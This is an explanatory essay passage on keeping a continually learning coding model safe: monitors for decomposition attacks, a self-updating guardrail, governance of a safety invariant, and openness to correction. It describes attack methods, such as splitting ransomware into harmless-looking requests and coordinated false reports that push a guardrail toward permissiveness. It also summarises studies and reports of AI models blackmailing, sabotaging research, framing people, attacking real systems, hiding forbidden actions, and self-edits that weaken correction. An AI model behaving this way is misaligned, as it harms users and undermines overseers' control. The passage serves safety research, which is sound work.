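Most parts of a ransomware program also occur in backup software, which finds files, encrypts them and sends them to a server. CodeBot could write each part in a separate conversation without changing which requests it refuses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls this a decomposition attack, a sequence of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal none of them could accomplish alone.

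An invariant that covers one request at a time can't forbid a sequence of harmless requests whose answers combine into something dangerous. Listing the parts as dangerous would freeze the system's responses to many ordinary programming requests. Listing the combinations is impractical, since 1,000 harmless parts form about 166 million sets of three.

The dangerous set could instead contain whole conversations, with a monitor that reads each one as it develops. The benchmark marks three points in a record of an agent's actions: its first commitment to anything harmful, its first commitment to the overall goal, and the action that accomplishes that goal. The time from the first point to the last is the harm window. In one record, the agent completes the harm by sending an email at message 68. A monitor that recognises the plan before that email can still prevent the harm, even if it misjudged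 some earlier steps.

The monitor needs access to all the relevant steps, though. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that judging requests together can stop this kind of harm only if the service can recognise which requests belong together. When CodeBot acts as an agent, a shield on its commands gives some protection that doesn't depend on the conversations. It could block any program that tries to encrypt thousands of files, no matter how innocent the user's requests for the code looked. But it can't stop someone from running the finished program on another computer.

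### Harmless neighbours

In the two-weight example, x₂ measures how defensive a request's purpose seems to be. Suppose harmless questions about malware have values spread evenly from 0.8 to 1, while malware requests, some of them well disguised, have values spread evenly from 0 to 0.95. The developer protects the responses to all requests below some threshold:

| Threshold for x₂ | Harmless questions frozen | Malware requests left unprotected |
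|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 0% |

A wide boundary around dangerous requests makes CodeBot's over-refusals permanent, but a narrow one leaves a gap that attackers can find, so the 5% in the table could account for most of the actual harm. No threshold avoids both problems because harmful and harmless requests overlap, so the developer needs other information to tell them apart.

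LiSA (Lifelong Safety Adaptation) collects such facts after release. It is a guardrail, a model that allows or refuses each request to an AI agent, and its weights never change. Users report some of its mistakes, and at the end of each day a larger model turns the new reports into general written policies. One policy is that sharing public information is appropriate even for people in confidential jobs.

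LiSA also groups similar past cases. If a group contains both cases the guardrail should have allowed and cases it should have refused, LiSA writes narrow local rules from the details that differ. In one group, about a friend's attendance at a public lecture, the right decision depended on whether the lecture was an ordinary talk or a fringe event. The guardrail reads the relevant policies and rules along with each new request.

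Mixed groups deserve this attention because any single decision for the whole group gets some cases wrong. If a group makes up 10% of all requests and the guardrail should refuse 30% of the group's requests, allowing the whole group causes errors on 3% of all requests. Perfect local rules would remove those errors, but they would not improve results in a group where every case has the same answer.

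Kim and colleagues tested LiSA in simulated use lasting five or ten days, with three collections of cases about privacy and harmful agents. The mean of the guardrail's F1 scores for allowing and refusing rose from 0.818 to 0.962. Without local rules, it reached 0.931.

The results suggest that specific rules can separate near neighbours better than general policies alone. But LiSA changes the boundary while keeping the model fixed, and CodeBot's developer wants the opposite. Using LiSA as the detector in front of a frozen copy would therefore break the guarantee, which requires a fixed detector.

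### Dangers that appear later

A question about how a software library checks passwords may be harmless in March, dangerous in April after someone finds a flaw in the check, and harmless again once everyone has installed the fix. Laws and company policies change too, and somebody has to notice when the set of dangerous inputs should change with them.

CodeBot's own learning can also change what is dangerous. Its rule for known vulnerabilities is to give limited help with a warning. At release, this might mean a paragraph that only an expert could turn into an attack. After six months of learning about exploits, CodeBot might write a paragraph of the same length, with the same warning, that lets a beginner do the same. The type of response hasn't changed, so an invariant that protects only the type would still hold. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training doesn't prevent this,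 because a system that learns in use can learn it later.

Requiring identical outputs on dangerous inputs would keep a model's responses from becoming more useful to attackers, but it would also preserve responses that turn out to be wrong. Paediatricians in the United States used to advise parents to keep syrup of ipecac at home to induce vomiting in a child who had swallowed poison. In 2003 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against using it routinely. Questions about poisoned children are likely to be classed as dangerous, and a model whose responses to them were fixed in 2002 would still give the old advice.

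In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "dangerous inputs" differently, to mean situations in which an AI system could succeed if it went rogue. Whether an input is dangerous then depends on what the system can do. Giving CodeBot access to a company's server might be safe at release but dangerous after CodeBot has become much better at hacking, even if the instructions are identical.

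A developer can review the set regularly and after events such as the discovery of a major vulnerability or a jump in the model's scores on hacking tests. The review should check both the form of the responses and what they allow people to do. For CodeBot's paragraph, evaluators could give the current version to beginners in a sandbox and see how far they get.

### Amending the invariant

Adding even one request to the dangerous set can require shrinking the certified box, which leaves less room for corrections. The certified box for the two-weight CodeBot let w₂ move by 1.7 either way, and the antivirus correction ended at the corner (0.6, −0.7). Suppose the developer adds the better disguised malware request, (1, 0.95). It scores −0.065 at that corner, so CodeBot already complies with it. Narrowing the range of w₂ to 1.6 either way moves CodeBot to (0.6, −0.6), where this request scores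 0.03 and CodeBot refuses it. The antivirus question then scores exactly 0, so CodeBot still answers it, but with no margin.

Adding to the list usually makes a system more cautious, so a company might let one security engineer do it within an hour of learning about a new flaw. Removing a request or loosening a required response is riskier, so someone who gains nothing from the change should have to approve it. When an update fails its tests, engineers will be tempted to make it pass with a small edit to the list. The company could guard against this by forbidding any loosening while a failed update is waiting for release.

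The learning system shouldn't be able to amend the invariant. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a gate on an agent's edits to how it learns gives no protection if the agent can rewrite the gate. They suggest putting the gate where the agent can't change it, for example in hardware or an external approval system.

Users often notice mistakes that nobody else does, but their reports can be mistaken or dishonest. LiSA therefore requires evidence before it uses a general policy. It counts the reports that support the policy (s) and contradict it (c), and describes the policy's unknown reliability by a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, a standard way of turning such counts into a range of plausible values. LiSA uses the policy only if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the percentile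 is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

This is 0.22 after one supporting report, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five, so the policy needs five. With one contradiction it needs about seven. Simple accuracy would be 100% after the first report.

To test this, Kim and colleagues reversed 20% of the reports at random. The middle row shows an adapted version of an earlier method, ReasoningBank, which writes general policies but has no evidence threshold.

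| Guardrail | Score with correct reports | Score with 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| General policies only | 0.936 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.917 |

Attackers wouldn't make mistakes at random. Five people who agreed on the same false report could get a permissive policy past the threshold if nobody contradicted them. LiSA can set a higher threshold for permissive policies. At 0.9, attackers would need 28 uncontradicted reports. Kim and colleagues don't claim to have shown that separate thresholds work as intended, because their simulations didn't test this well.

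Amendments to the invariant would be easier to review if each version had a number, a date, a reason and a named approver. This alone would not prevent drift, because small amendments add up, just as small weight updates do. If each amendment may remove up to 1% of the requests still listed, 50 amendments could leave only 61% of the original list. If a full review were required once more than 5% of the original list had been removed, the sixth 1% amendment would trigger it.

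When LiSA rebuilds its policies, it keeps the counts collected during use only for policies whose wording is unchanged. An amended invariant should likewise need new tests, since a good result for the old version is little evidence about requests added since.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public record of this kind for company goals. For example, it preserves the original wording of a goal to develop a better internal method for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic set the goal on 19 February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, completed it on 6 October and removed it from the current list on 19 October. Outsiders can still compare the result with the original goal. A full list of dangerous requests would be harder to publish because attackers could look for what was missing. An outside auditor might have to keep that record instead.

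### Fixed responses or general values

Researchers disagree about how much even a well-maintained list can achieve. The main argument for fixing responses to listed inputs is that anyone with the list can check those responses. This argument is most convincing for a few grave dangers that change slowly, such as help with biological weapons. Carlsmith (2025) defends a similarly limited aim for motivations. He argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

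Nobody can safely test a system by giving it a real chance to go rogue. Carlsmith's plan starts with getting an AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, and that good behaviour must then carry over to dangerous ones. Developers who try to train general values rely on the same kind of generalisation.

The best evidence that it can work comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases. Further training produced these rates:

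| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same kind of examples, but more of them | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the training for the last row, the model only gave advice in a chat, which was quite unlike the test. This training also produced the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the danger of training on a list of situations. It was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

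In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training aimed at harmlessness, while CodeBot's would reward code that users accept.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), a later assessment from the same company, is much less encouraging. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also writes that Claude and other AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic had used Kutasov and colleagues' methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so at least some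 of these failures probably happened despite those methods.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training generalises to some very different situations and some doesn't. Lindsey describes priorities and gives no comparable experiment, but his account is seven months newer and draws on experience with more capable models, so it is the better guide to what a developer should expect by default. Kutasov and colleagues' finding that explanations work better than examples of good behaviour alone is still useful to a developer deciding what to do about it.

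Neither shows whether CodeBot would still have good values after a thousand updates. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also worked on held-out tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training CodeBot would go through.

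Filtering CodeBot's new lessons for bad values may not be enough to preserve the good ones. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied unwanted habits that Gemini had picked up from answers written by another model. For two of the habits, dropping a small set of prompts from training had no effect, but having a different model answer the same prompts removed them. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly which features of the answers carried the habits. If CodeBot learns from its own earlier answers, a bad habit might persist through answers that look harmless.

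*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests repeating a small amount of character training before each day's release. This could counteract some of the drift, but the essay also predicts that capable agents will reflect on their goals. An agent that found helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict might decide that one matters more than the other and store that conclusion. Its values would then change even if everything it learned from its users was harmless.

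### Staying open to correction

Wang and colleagues propose preserving a different property. They call a self-modifying agent teachable if, after any edits to itself that its overseers allow, it can still learn from corrections, new constraints and changed goals. They worry that an agent could keep behaving well while corrections gradually lost their effect.

The two-weight CodeBot shows how this could happen. If its step size for corrections fell from 0.5 to 0.005, all its current responses would stay the same, so a test of its refusals would not detect the change. But the antivirus correction, which used to work in one step, would now take 138 steps before CodeBot answered the question.

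Wang and colleagues accept that hard constraints are often the safest immediate defence, but they object that these constraints limit what an agent does now without guaranteeing that people can correct it later. They also argue that constitutions help only as long as the agent continues to apply and update the principles in new situations. They would therefore reject any self-edit that reduced the agent's response to correction below a set level, even if it improved performance. To measure that response, a developer could apply a fixed batch of corrections to a copy of the agent and see how far the change carries over to new cases.

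Their own experiment offers little support so far. They trained a small classifier on artificial data and let one version continue past a fixed training budget. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%, but the benefit of a standard correction fell from 0.50 to 0.44 percentage points. The spread of each figure was more than five times that difference.

Openness to correction can also conflict with a safety invariant. CodeBot's impatient users are correcting it too, and a system that learned equally well from everyone would soon learn to write exploits for them. A certified box has the opposite problem, because it would also block a developer's correction to outdated advice about poisoning. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving some of the model's capacity for supervised corrections, so that ordinary learning can't use it up. A developer could test such a design by submitting the same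 correction through the supervised channel and through ordinary user feedback. Only the supervised version should change the protected response and similar ones.
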